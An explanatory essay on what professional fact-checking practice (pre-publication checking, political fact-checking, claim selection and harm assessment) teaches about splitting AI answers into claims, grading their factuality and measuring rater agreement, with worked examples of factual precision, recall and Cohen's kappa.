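# What professional fact-checking teaches about training and grading the factuality of AI models

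## How fact-checkers work and how AI answers are graded

Fact-checking is the practice of testing statements of fact against evidence. Magazines and newspapers check their own articles before publishing them. Over the past twenty years or so, independent organisations have also publicly checked what politicians say and what spreads online. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now have a similar job. They need to know how often a model's answers contain false statements, and they want to train the model to produce fewer. So they have the answers graded for truth, either by a person, called a rater, or by another language model, called an LLM judge.

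Fact-checking and grading AI answers both start with a claim, a single statement that evidence could show to be true or false, and end with a verdict on it. Journalists have had far longer to work out the steps in between, and have developed separate methods for two rather different situations.

### Checking an article before it appears

Pre-publication checking means verifying the statements in a piece while there is still time to change them. The New Yorker runs the best-known department. In his 2002 lecture *Fact-Checking at The New Yorker*, Peter Canby said its checkers begin by asking the writer how the piece came together, collecting the writer's sources, and taking the article apart. If the writer relied on a government geological report, the checker reads the report to see whether the writer understood it. The department also checks poems, cartoons and the table of contents.

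Checkers have a great advantage in their access to the writer's material and to the people in the piece. Until the mid-1990s, New Yorker writers handed over books, clippings and phone numbers but kept their notes. After a long libel case over quotations in a profile by Janet Malcolm, the magazine began to ask for notes, tapes and transcripts as well. Checkers also call the people in the piece but never read them their quotations, because people who dislike how they sound tend to retract what they said. Canby wanted checkers to review the notes and make the calls, since notes can also be wrong.

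The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Fact-checking 101* tells the checker to read the story through, mark every fact, contact sources early because they take time to reply, work on the easy facts while waiting, and tick off each fact once it checks out. A guide from GIJN, the Global Investigative Journalism Network, mentions reporters who copy each statement of fact into a spreadsheet alongside its source. AI researchers call this claim decomposition, which means splitting a text into claims that can each be checked separately. The guide also includes a test for when to stop, from the checking desk at The Intercept, an American news site. The checker asks whether the evidence could persuade a sceptic and whether they can imagine counter-evidence that would force a correction.

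Checking this way is slow. Canby and a colleague once spent two months on excerpts from Neil Sheehan's Vietnam book *A Bright Shining Lie*, and travelled to Washington to work through twenty-five filing cabinets of Sheehan's papers. They found nothing to change in the excerpts. Few newsrooms can pay for such thorough checking. Full-time checkers are now rare, according to GIJN, and most reporters check their own stories.

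### Checking what other people have said

Political fact-checkers check statements that other people have already made public, including health rumours and viral posts as well as political claims. They pick a few statements and publish their verdicts. Full Fact, a British charity, selects claims from politicians, public institutions, the media and viral content, and does not check opinions. PolitiFact, an American site, rates statements on a scale it calls the Truth-O-Meter. Neither organisation has a right to see the speaker's notes.

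Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein interviewed ten fact-checking professionals from five continents for *Show Me the Work* (2025). Each interview lasted about an hour, and the fact-checkers talked through a claim they had recently handled. Because only ten people described their own habits, and did so in English, the interviews are weak evidence of how often fact-checkers do any particular thing. They are better evidence of what steps fact-checkers take, and the interviewees largely agreed about those steps with each other and with earlier studies.

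Fact-checkers first choose which claims to check. *Fact-checking what matters (2026)* estimates that there are hundreds of thousands of false claims a day, so most go unchecked. Interviewees found claims in trending posts and in tips from the public. Tips matter most for private messaging apps, which nobody can search. A Nigerian journalist described a weekly meeting where reporters submit claims and the editor asks which are spreading and which they can check. The choice also depends on available evidence and staff time, and different outlets seldom choose the same claims.

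Fact-checkers' choice of claims strongly affects the share they rate true or false. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) draws on 214,646 claims that fact-checkers around the world had rated and tagged in a shared data format. When the ratings were sorted into three groups, 76.3% were false, 4.3% true and the rest unclear. *Fact-check?* (2026) reports that 8.0% of verdicts were "true" in a collection of English-language checks from 39 organisations. The exception in that collection is Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions and rated 73.7% of claims "true". These percentages describe the claims that checkers choose to examine, so they don't measure the share of public statements that are false.

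Next the checker contacts the person who made the claim and asks what it is based on. That person may have a source that nobody else has noticed, or may have misremembered one. Warren and colleagues list the apparent originator of a claim among the primary sources that checkers seek, along with court documents, official statements and original footage. The interviewees considered gathering this evidence the core of the job. A Ukrainian journalist avoided citing news stories because the media add interpretation, and a Polish checker went to migration officials for migration figures. When no document answered the question, the interviewees asked officials or academics.

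Several interviewees struggled to explain how they turn evidence into a verdict, and one spoke of instinct. They could, however, describe the review that follows. At one Polish organisation, everybody on the team has to agree before an article appears, because the organisation expects people with different views to catch each other's bias. PolitiFact told the American Press Institute that three editors vote on the rating and sometimes split between neighbouring labels such as "half true" and "mostly true".

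The next stage is publication, about which the interviewees were most insistent. All ten wanted readers to be able to repeat the check by opening the same website, using the same database or turning to the same page. One Polish checker avoided all paid tools for detecting AI-generated or AI-manipulated media because readers without a subscription could not run them. Another thought that labelling claims true or false without an explanation would amount to censorship. The interviewees admitted that the published account is tidier than the research was, but readers can still follow it and object.

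Objections sometimes succeed. PolitiFact's stated policy is to note a correction on the original item and change the ruling if the mistake is serious enough. Full Fact also asks the people it has checked to correct or retract what they said.

### Grading a model's answer

Like a magazine draft, a chatbot's answer runs to several paragraphs and makes a claim in nearly every sentence, and the grader would like to check them all. But the grader has less access to the source of a claim than a political fact-checker, who can call the person who made it. A model keeps no reporting notes, and asking it where a sentence came from only produces more text to check.

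The usual method of grading AI answers goes back to *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which splits each answer into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. Earlier graders had often judged whole sentences, but a ChatGPT sentence of the time held 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Failing a sentence for any error treats one mistake the same as complete fabrication, and raters differ in what they take a "partly supported" label to mean.

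In one study, three systems wrote biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. A language model first split each answer into individual facts, and human annotators revised the split. Other annotators then compared every fact with English Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant. "Not supported" covered both facts that Wikipedia contradicted and facts it didn't mention. For example, one answer said that the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen in November 2023, but the date on Wikipedia is November 2020. Another answer listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among the films of the actress Julia Faye, and this was also labelled not supported because neither her Wikipedia page nor the film's mentions the other.

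The labels combine into a score, factual precision:

factual precision = supported claims ÷ checked claims

If the evidence supports 24 of an answer's 30 checked claims, the answer scores 80%. The average scores for biographies, excluding refusals, were 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for Perplexity AI, which could search the web. These systems are long out of date, but developers still score answers in much the same way.

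Min and colleagues state the formula's three assumptions: whether the source supports a fact is beyond debate, the source does not contradict itself, and every fact counts equally. Biographies and Wikipedia come reasonably close to meeting the first two. The third differs from magazine practice, where checkers give top priority to anything libellous.

Precision also doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. A model can raise its score by writing less, or by abstaining, which means declining to answer or saying that it does not know. One fix is to also measure recall, which is how much correct information the answer supplies. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) set a target number of supported claims, K, and define recall as the number of supported claims divided by K, capped at 1. They combine precision and recall using the harmonic mean,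 an average that stays low if either one is low. Suppose K is 20. A short answer with 9 of 10 claims supported has higher precision than a longer one with 32 of 40 supported (0.9 versus 0.8), but its recall is only 0.45, compared with 1 for the longer answer, so its combined score is lower (0.6 versus 0.89).

Grading by hand cost Min and colleagues about $4 per biography, so they also built an automatic version. Most later work has automated every step. *ElementCheck* (2026) summarises several successors. SAFE uses a language model to split the answer into facts and search the web for each one, so it doesn't depend on Wikipedia. VeriScore extracts only the claims that evidence could settle. VeriFastScore trains one small model to extract and verify all the claims in roughly a single pass. The older pipelines handle each claim separately and can repeat searches. *EAVer* (2026) groups related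 claims and reuses the evidence, much as a fact-checker would use one good document to check several claims.

Developers use the same methods on their own models. For one set of tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company's o3 model listed the factual claims in an answer that were relevant to the question. Other copies of o3 took those claims in batches of ten, searched the web, and marked each one true, false or unsure. In a separate test on prompts typical of ChatGPT use, OpenAI reported that GPT-5's reasoning version had a 65% lower rate of claims with any error, minor or major, than o3, and 78% fewer answers with at least one major error. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI used conversations in which users had flagged a mistake. It scored each new answer on whether it contained any error and whether it repeated the flagged one.

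Developers can use this kind of score to compare models or as a reward, a number that rates a model's answer during training.

Developers disclose their methods less consistently than fact-checkers do. OpenAI published the exact grading prompts for its o3 procedure. But when Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy looked in an OpenAI system card for the method behind an internal hallucination benchmark, they found "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

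### Measuring whether two raters agree

If two competent people check the same claim and reach different verdicts, at least one verdict is wrong or the question was unclear. Researchers therefore give some claims to two raters and count how often they match. The raw percentage misleads when one label is much more common than the others, because raters who mostly say "false" will match often whatever they read. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

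kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Take an invented case in which two raters judge 100 claims:

| | Rater B: false | Rater B: true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: false | 80 | 6 | 86 |
| Rater A: true | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 88 of the 100 claims, so observed agreement is 88%. Each rater says "false" 86% of the time. If they assigned labels at random at those rates, both would say "false" on 0.86 × 0.86 of the claims, about 74%, and both would say "true" on 0.14 × 0.14, about 2%. Chance agreement is therefore about 76%, and kappa is 0.12 ÷ 0.24, or about 0.50. Kappa is much lower than observed agreement because the raters often disagreed about which claims were true. The table shows that at least one rater called 20 claims true, but both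 did so for only 8 of them. Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the idea to more than two raters.

Labels this lopsided are normal in fact-checking because of how checkers select claims. Labels for model answers usually lean the other way, towards "supported", which has the same effect on raw agreement. In the *FActScore* study, two annotators agreed on 88% of the labels for Perplexity AI, the same share as in the invented case, but the labels were more evenly spread. If both annotators used the three labels at the rates Min and colleagues report for the whole set, chance agreement would be about 55% and kappa about 0.73.

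Correcting for chance agreement matters for the GPT-5 figures too. To validate the grader it used on ChatGPT-style prompts, OpenAI had people independently judge claims that the grader had extracted, and they agreed with it on 75%. This is raw agreement, and if the people and the grader had each marked 85% of claims correct, they would have agreed on 74.5% by chance alone. OpenAI's case for trusting the grader rests more on a manual review of the disagreements, in which its staff found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did.

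## What counts as a checkable claim

Raters have to agree on which sentences make factual claims before they can agree on verdicts, and chatbot answers mix facts with advice, guesses and encouragement. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), annotators found factual claims in 63% of the sentences in a sample of Microsoft Copilot answers. A grader who treats the other 37% as claims will find no evidence for them and mark the answer down.

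A claim is checkable if evidence could show it to be true or false and it is specific enough for a checker to know what evidence to look for. Metropolitansky and Larson gave their annotators both conditions, along with examples of sentences that don't meet them. "Technological progress should be inclusive" is an opinion, "Try to show appreciation to your friends" is advice, and "AI could lead to advancements in healthcare" is speculation. Other sentences are too general, such as the statement that companies can make their innovations socially responsible by putting ethics first.

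Often only part of a sentence is checkable. One Copilot answer said that an explosion can spin a neutron star to "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second. A fact-checker can check the rotation rate, but not whether it is "mind blowing".

Advice and hedged sentences can imply checkable claims. "Never take these two medicines together" is advice, but it depends on the claim that the combination is dangerous. If a grader discards every sentence containing "could", an answer can suggest that a herb could cure cancer without anyone looking at the trials. In both cases, the rater can write out the implied claim and check it.

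### Full Fact's seven categories

During the 2015 British election, Full Fact defined a claim as "an assertion about the world that can be checked", and encouraged its media-monitoring volunteers to ask a fact-checker when in doubt. As the volunteers collected more claims, this definition proved too loose. *Towards Automated Factchecking* (Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues, 2018) replaced it with seven categories. Volunteers picked one category for each sentence, and the researchers then converted the categories into "claim" or "not a claim". The researchers expected this to leave less room for personal bias than a direct yes-or-no question.

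| Category | Example | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Not a claim | "What do you think?" | 54.8% |
| Other type of claim | "He has advocated for a junk food tax" | 23.3% |
| Quantity in the past or present | "Free schools are outperforming state schools" | 9.9% |
| Prediction | A forecast that school funding will fall by 5% | 4.4% |
| Personal experience | "I can't save for a deposit" | 3.0% |
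| Correlation or causation | "Grammar schools don't aid social mobility" | 2.6% |
| Current laws or rules | How many children one adult may look after | 1.9% |

The sentences came from the subtitles of four British political television programmes, and 80 volunteers labelled them. The shares cover the 4,080 sentences on which a majority chose the same category.

Personal experience has its own category because no public record will settle a claim such as "I woke up at 7am today," even though it is either true or false. The team left out importance because it thought fact-checkers should judge that, and because importance can change with the news. It also dropped an earlier label for trivial claims, because one person may find a claim such as "The NHS is there for everyone" trivial while another reads it as a claim about legal entitlement.

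Volunteers agreed only moderately on the seven categories, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46. When the researchers reduced the categories to claims and non-claims, alpha was 0.70 if they counted only quantities as claims and set aside predictions and personal experience, and 0.53 if they counted quantities, correlations, laws and predictions as claims. They chose the wider definition despite the lower agreement because fact-checkers didn't want to miss claims. The most common disagreement was between "other type of claim" and "not a claim", and the wider definition treats both as non-claims.

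### Four hard cases

Given the sentence "The policy failed," a checker can confirm that the policy existed, but can't test "failed" without knowing what would have counted as success. If the previous sentence mentions a target of 100,000 new homes, for example, the checker can test whether the government built that many. If the answer gives no measure of success, the sentence is an opinion, and the rater should leave it out of the score.

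Full Fact's scheme treats rankings as quantities, so "the largest importer from the Eurozone" is checkable. "One of the largest" is harder to check because it gives no cut-off and often no measure, and a company can have a huge staff but middling revenue. Evidence can still settle extreme cases. For example, a bank that ranks 900th worldwide on every measure isn't one of the largest. A sensible rule is to check the claim when every reasonable cut-off would give the same verdict. This rule doesn't work for "one of the best", which has no agreed measure.

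**A true sentence can have a false implication.** "Crime rose after the new mayor took office" may be true in a year when crime rose everywhere. The sentence only gives an order of events, but many readers will think the mayor was responsible. Some verdict scales have a label for missing context. Another option is to write out the implied claim and check it separately, though raters will sometimes disagree about what a sentence implies. When a volunteer on Full Fact's project asked about a rhetorical question on Brussels officials and bananas, the team took a similar approach and classified questions by the claims they implicitly contain.

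An accurate quotation can repeat a false statement. "The minister said the vaccine causes infertility" contains two claims, one about what the minister said and one about the vaccine. A recording can prove the first while medical evidence refutes the second. The sentence is a correct answer if the user asked what the minister said, but if the user asked whether the vaccine is safe, a rater who checks only the quotation will pass a dangerous answer. The rater should therefore extract both claims and use the question to decide whether the claim about the vaccine counts toward the grade.

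Forecasts by named bodies work the same way. A checker can establish today whether an institute made a forecast, but has to wait to find out whether it was right. Sometimes it isn't clear how much of a sentence comes from the named source. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of an answer that began "According to CNN", praised solar power, and added that it could dominate the American grid within ten years. The prediction about the grid could be CNN's or the chatbot's own.

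### Splitting an answer into claims

Suppose an answer about an invented city reads: "Norvale opened its tram network in 1998. It now carries twice as many passengers as the buses, and every city should copy it." Claim decomposition would go roughly like this:

1. Split the text into sentences and mark the parts that evidence could settle.
2. Drop "every city should copy it", which is a recommendation.
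3. Replace "it" with "Norvale's tram network".
4. Restore the time and the comparison, so that "now" becomes the date of the answer and "the buses" becomes "Norvale's buses".
5. Write out the claims: Norvale's tram network opened in 1998, and on the date of the answer it carried twice as many passengers as Norvale's buses.

The comparison has to stay a single claim. If it were split into "the trams carry passengers" and "the buses carry passengers", both would pass, but the comparison the answer made would go unchecked.

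Early methods such as *FActScore* and SAFE had no step for removing statements that can't be checked. That did little harm in biographies, which consist almost entirely of facts. It works badly for an answer that compares a plant pigment to a superhero's cape, because no source will confirm the comparison. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) therefore extracts only verifiable claims, defined as those that describe a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. It keeps "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" as one claim, which passes only if the evidence supports the founder, the year and the place.

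When three people compared VeriScore's lists of claims with SAFE's, they preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. VeriScore found about two claims per sentence in biographies and almost none in short stories, as it should. Researchers still use VeriScore. For example, *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses it as its main measure of factuality, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

Metropolitansky and Larson's own method, Claimify, also begins by filtering. It then looks for ambiguity, as in "They will update the policy next year", and checks whether readers who had seen the question and the surrounding text would agree on one meaning. If they wouldn't, Claimify discards the sentence, including any clear parts. Otherwise it writes out the claims and puts anything it inferred from context in square brackets, so a checker can see which words it added.

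Metropolitansky and Larson compared the methods against their annotators' labels:

| Method | Sentences with a factual claim from which it extracted something | Sentences without a factual claim that it skipped |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 99.5% | 6.5% |
| VeriScore | 67.8% | 97.9% |
| Claimify | 93.9% | 88.3% |

By these figures, SAFE would send nearly every opinion to be checked, while VeriScore would leave about a third of the factual sentences unchecked. Claimify may lead partly because its developers and the annotators shared a definition of what counts as a checkable claim, since one of the developers was an annotator and settled the disagreements.

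### How stable the claims are

Language models rarely invent claims when they extract them from a text. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. Of these, 409 were faithful to the answer, though a reader couldn't understand 13 of the 410 without the surrounding text. The model missed 3 claims. The answers were biographies and factual pieces on subjects such as mountains and chemical elements, which are about the easiest texts to split into claims.

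Missing context is a bigger problem than those 13 claims suggest, because a claim can lose context and still seem complete. Metropolitansky and Larson describe a podcast about electric vehicles in which a guest, John Smith, supports government regulations. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" seems complete, but a search might show that Smith opposes regulation of healthcare, and the claim could then be judged false. To measure this problem, they wrote a fuller version of each claim, searched for evidence for each version separately, and compared the verdicts. For each of the four methods they tested, the verdicts differed for 11% to 14% of claims. Some of those differences may be due only to different search results.

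The number of claims extracted from a text also varies widely by method. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on the same collections of text. The average number of claims per text ranged from 1.66, for a method that often leaves the text unsplit, to 22.92 for *FActScore*'s instructions. VeriScore's instructions produced an average of 8.33.

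How an answer is split into claims affects its factual precision, which is the share of its claims that are true. Suppose an answer contains one false sentence and one true one, "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". If each sentence counts as one claim, the answer scores 50%. Splitting the true sentence by state raises the score to 67%. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that one could extract three more claims from it: that some state has banned plastic bags, that California has banned something, and that California exists. Adding those raises the score to 83%, although the answer hasn't changed. Scores are therefore comparable only when the same method is used to split answers into claims.

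People identify claims fairly consistently when they start from the same draft list. In *VISTA*, Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025) gave three linguistics students 227 chatbot turns that a model had already split into claims. The students could add, edit or delete claims before labelling them. When one student's final list was compared with another's as the answer key, the mean F1, which combines precision and recall, was 0.86. The shared draft must have helped, so students who split the text from scratch would probably agree less. They also agreed well on the labels for matching claims, with an alpha of 0.83.

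Even so, their agreed labels differed from the original datasets' labels in 26.4% of turns. Usually, the students had found something unverifiable in a turn the dataset had passed. Of 52 such turns, 34 contained unsupported or contradicted claims and 18 contained subjective or uncertain statements. Splitting may have made the students read more closely, but their instructions also differed from the original annotators', which Lewis and colleagues acknowledge could explain part of the gap.

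Interpretive claims are harder to check. *FECT* (Shin, Matharu and colleagues, 2025) studied one-sentence summaries of customer service calls, such as "The customer chose the plan for specific dentist coverage". Two annotators working without a guideline reached a Cohen's kappa of only 0.28. The researchers then asked them to separate concrete words, such as "plan" and "dentist", from interpretive ones, such as "chose", and to check the relation between the two kinds as a further step. Kappa rose to 0.58.

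Agreement among annotators reached 0.82 only after the team removed claims on which people could reasonably disagree. Most of these concerned a customer's feelings or the reason for a decision. In one call, a customer said they were "concerned" about a missing insurance card, and annotators couldn't agree whether that supported the claim that the customer was frustrated. Removing such claims makes sense when building a test with known answers, but the 0.82 applies only to the claims that remain. Raters grading real answers will also see disputed claims and need a label for them.

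### When splitting helps the checker

There is some evidence that smaller claims are easier to verify. Bouchard and colleagues had two language models grade the same material, and their grades agreed more on single claims (kappa 0.78 to 0.84) than on whole sentences (0.63 to 0.70).

Agreement isn't accuracy, however. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tested whether splitting leads to more correct verdicts on the original claim. "Alignment" here means matching each piece of evidence to the part of the claim it concerns. They took 399 complex rumours posted on Twitter during breaking news and split them into 1,169 sub-claims. Annotators labelled the sub-claims and marked the sentences in news reports that settled them. A language model, Qwen3-14B, then judged whether the rumours were true or false, with different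 kinds of help:

| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole rumour and all the evidence | 0.56 |
| Sub-claims with correct labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.59 |
| Sub-claims with correct labels, each with its own evidence | 0.63 |
| Sub-claims without labels, each with its own evidence | 0.55 |
| Sub-claims with a model's labels, each with its own evidence | 0.60 |
| Sub-claims with a model's labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.43 |

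Splitting a claim into sub-claims clearly helped when each sub-claim came with its own evidence and a correct label. When the same evidence was repeated for every sub-claim, the gain was small enough to be due to chance, and wrong labels in that setup made results much worse. On a separate collection of fact-checks, splitting without labels or matched evidence lowered F1 from 0.76 to 0.69.

These results come from one fairly small model, and stronger models may handle a large amount of evidence better. They still suggest that a grader should look for evidence for each claim separately. Akhter and colleagues also found that labelling a sub-claim "unverified" did less harm to the final verdict than giving it a confident wrong label, which is a good reason to let raters say they can't tell.

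### What splitting can lose

A journalist might object that people don't read articles as lists of claims. Suppose an answer says that a charity's director resigned in March and that police opened an investigation into the charity in April. Both statements are true and would pass a fact-check, but the director left because of illness and the investigation concerns a predecessor. Most readers will wrongly connect the resignation to the investigation.

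Better splitting solves part of this problem. Song and colleagues discuss a sentence saying that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. If a grader reduces it to the fact that Johnson was impeached, the claim about the precedent is lost. Magomere and colleagues' model lists relations such as cause, time, comparison and who said what before it splits a sentence, then keeps them in the claims. But the model splits one sentence at a time and uses the neighbouring sentences only as context. Neither sentence states the link between the resignation and the investigation, so the model has no relation to keep.

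The closest experimental evidence concerns contradictions. Lewis and colleagues tested their method on 500 dialogues, half of which contained a turn that contradicted an earlier one. Checking claims without the full conversation missed many contradictions, because claims such as "The assistant's brother lives out of town" and "The assistant's brother lives ..." could describe two brothers. When GPT-5 received the whole dialogue along with the claims, its F1 rose from 25 to 86 out of 100. It did slightly better, at 89, when it judged the dialogue without splitting it into claims, but three of the five models did better with claims plus the full dialogue. A contradiction is easier to define than a misleading impression, so these figures show only that checking claims out of context can miss a problem that is visible in the whole text.

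A rubric can include both kinds of judgement. After checking the individual claims, the rater writes down the main conclusion an ordinary reader would draw from the answer and checks that too. This check needs its own score, because if it counted as just one more claim, a misleading answer with 30 supported claims would still score 97%. Raters will probably agree less about the overall impression than about dates and names, since it often depends on motives and causes, the kind of claim that divided the annotators in *FECT*. Developers should measure agreement on the overall impression separately before they rely on its score.

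## Which claims to check and how much each should count

Once a grader has a list of an answer's claims, the simplest approach is to check them all and count each one equally. Magazine fact-checkers already check every claim, but political fact-checkers can't. Andy Dudfield, Full Fact's head of AI, estimated in 2025 that its software detects perhaps half a million checkable items a day, according to News Machines' *How Full Fact scales human fact checking with AI*. The charity published over 750 fact checks and related pieces that year, according to Full Fact's *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025), or about two a day.

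Anyone who checks everything can calculate an error rate. If a magazine's checkers find 6 mistakes among the 200 statements in a draft, 3% were wrong, not counting any mistakes they missed. A political fact-checker who publishes six "false" verdicts can't calculate this, because nobody checked the other statements. Grading an AI model involves both situations, because the grader can check every claim in an answer, but somebody first has to choose a few dozen or a few hundred questions from everything people ask.

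### How fact-checkers choose

The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) sets the profession's common rules. IFCN's *The commitments of the Code of Principles* lists 31 criteria on which organisations must satisfy independent assessors to earn its badge. Organisations must choose claims mainly by reach and importance, publish a short statement of how they choose, and explain individual choices where possible. They must not concentrate unduly on any one side.

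A fact-checker can avoid undue concentration on one party without checking every party equally often. In its report on the code's 2020 revision, IFCN said that parties in most countries rarely produce the same number of checkable claims, and it warned against false balance. If one party makes three times as many doubtful claims as another, a checker who insists on equal numbers will have to skip serious claims from the first party or add minor ones from the second. The code doesn't define how much concentration is undue, so the assessors have to judge.

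The code's selection criteria don't mention harm, although a checker could treat it as part of importance. Outlets often consider harm explicitly. Full Fact (2026) says it covers claims in public debate that are of public interest. In Computing's *Scaling up fact checking*, Dudfield listed more specific questions: what harm the bad information causes, where it is spreading, who said it, and what standards that person can be held to.

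Under its published criteria, PolitiFact chooses statements to check by considering whether they are verifiable, significant, and likely to be repeated, and whether a typical person would wonder if they are true. It also considers whether they seem misleading or sound wrong. This last criterion makes sense for a newsroom with little time, since readers gain little from learning that an obviously true statement is true. It also means that PolitiFact looks for falsehoods, which affects what anyone can conclude from its verdicts.

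### How Full Fact judges harm

Reach is fairly easy to estimate from view counts, but harm is harder. In October 2026, the charity Full Fact reported in *What’s the harm?* that AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything it checks, and asked how much of it causes harm. The article is based on *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a joint study by Full Fact and the University of Westminster of 112 AI-generated or AI-altered items from January 2025 to March 2026. People in the UK saw these items tens of millions of times.

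The researchers first asked whether each item gave people a substantially false understanding or was only narrowly inaccurate. They judged 94 of the 112 items (83.9%) to be substantially false or misleading. They then asked separately whether the item could plausibly contribute to a specific consequence, such as vigilante violence, financial loss to a scam, damage to someone's health, or abuse serious enough to change how a person behaves. Only 46 items (41.1%) had substantive potential to do so. So at least 48 items were substantially false or misleading but had little or no potential for such consequences.

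The study also considered how many people a consequence could affect, and whether a single exposure could cause harm or the harm would build up through repetition. One possible outcome involved abuse of a specific individual, while 39 could have affected much or all of society.

The 112 items weren't a random sample, so the 41.1% isn't an estimate for AI fakes in general. The second judgement is also partly a forecast, and two careful people could disagree about whether a fake video will lead to unrest. Still, the two judgements are different, and a rater grading a chatbot can make both, deciding how wrong a claim is and what could happen to someone who believed it. Peter Cunliffe-Jones, who developed the underlying harm model, told an IFCN newsletter that fact-checkers should concentrate on what is most likely to do real harm, not just on what is wrong.

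### The dispute over selection

In 2013 the political scientists Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler criticised fact-checkers' methods in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*. They objected to several practices, including rating predictions and treating a statement that contains several facts as one fact. Their criticism of selection comes down to four premises:

1. Politicians make far more factual statements than anyone can check.
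2. Fact-checkers choose among them by news judgement, without a sampling rule that somebody else could repeat.
3. The statements that attract a journalist's attention probably differ from the rest, including in how often they are false.
4. When outlets add up their verdicts by speaker or party, readers may take the totals as a measure of honesty.

If all four hold, a politician's record on a fact-checking site depends on both how often the politician says false things and how often checkers choose to check them, and readers can't tell how much each contributes.

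Michelle Amazeen, a communication researcher, replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015) that Uscinski and Butler had made the selection error they criticised, by drawing examples from organisations that didn't all fact-check regularly or consistently. Amazeen added that they had relied on anecdotes without measuring how common the bad practices were. Amazeen's own study found that established fact-checkers' verdicts were highly consistent, and the article argued that fact-checking remains useful as long as politicians engage in unambiguous deception.

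The point about anecdotes is a good answer to the broader attack on fact-checking, since a few poor fact-checks can't show that most are poor. The consistency result is a much weaker answer to the criticism of how outlets select claims. Two outlets can agree on every claim they both check and still publish very different proportions of "false" verdicts if one picks more doubtful claims. In a comparison by Lee and colleagues, for instance, Snopes rated 28.7% of its checked claims true or mostly true, while PolitiFact rated 11% that way.

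The first of the four premises is beyond dispute, and PolitiFact's interest in statements that sound wrong supports the third. The IFCN code weakens the second by requiring organisations to explain how they choose claims, but two organisations could follow the code faithfully and still choose different ones. Uscinski and Butler's argument undermines the totals but not the individual verdicts, since a verdict can be sound however the checker found the claim.

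### Why published fact-checks can't give an error rate

The relation between what people say and what checkers publish is simple to write down if the verdicts are correct. Here "odds" means the number of false statements for each true one:

odds of "false" among checked statements = odds of "false" among all statements × (share of false statements checked ÷ share of true statements checked)

Suppose two politicians each make 1,000 factual statements, of which 100 are false. Fact-checkers examine 1% of each politician's true statements, which is 9 statements. They also examine 10 of the first politician's false statements and 20 of the second's, perhaps because the second has opponents who send in more tips. The first politician's record will show 10 false verdicts out of 19, or 53%, and the second's will show 20 out of 29, or 69%, even though both make false statements 10% of the time. Checking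 five times as many statements in the same proportions would leave the 53% and 69% unchanged.

Recovering the true rate requires knowing what share of the false statements and what share of the true statements the checkers examined. Finding those shares requires checking a random sample of the statements they skipped.

The same problem affects statistics about topics. ImageWhisperer's *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) found that 32% of 3,876 claims checked around the world involved AI, and presented the sample as giving "an idea of what's out there". Among Full Fact's checks, the share was nearly a quarter. Both figures may accurately describe what fact-checkers examined, but neither measures how much false content online comes from AI. Funding also affects which claims get checked. Full Fact found and rated some of its claims through a Meta programme that covers posts on Facebook,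 Instagram and Threads, so claims on those platforms have an additional way of getting into its archive.

AI researchers inherit these choices when they build datasets from fact-check articles. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) lists five such datasets, including AVeriTeC in English and CHEF in Chinese. An LLM judge that called every claim false would be right 76.3% of the time on the worldwide collection of fact-checks, because that is the share of ratings that were false. It would be right only 21% of the time on the claims in AI answers that the paper's annotators could settle. A more capable judge trained on fact-check articles could still be too ready to call a model's claims false.

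### A benchmark that records importance

Niwa and colleagues built a dataset, JSFactCheckBench, from AI answers to questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media. They picked 85 questions at random from a collection of 385 and generated two answers to each, using models drawn from a pool of eleven. A language model split the 170 answers into claims. After removing duplicates and unreadable claims, the team had 1,913, or about 11 per answer.

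Three professional annotators read each claim with its question and the full answer, then looked through up to ten web pages from approved sites. They labelled the claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information" as of a recorded date. They also labelled its importance to the question as main, supplementary or irrelevant. A main claim fully or partly answers the question on its own, a supplementary claim gives related information, and an irrelevant claim does neither. If the question is "What is the capital of Japan?", then "It is Tokyo" is a main claim, "It became the capital in 1869" is supplementary, and "Osaka is famous for its food culture" is irrelevant.

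Of the claims, 25.2% were main claims, 65.3% were supplementary and 9.4% were irrelevant. An ordinary factual precision score would therefore depend mostly on claims that don't answer the question.

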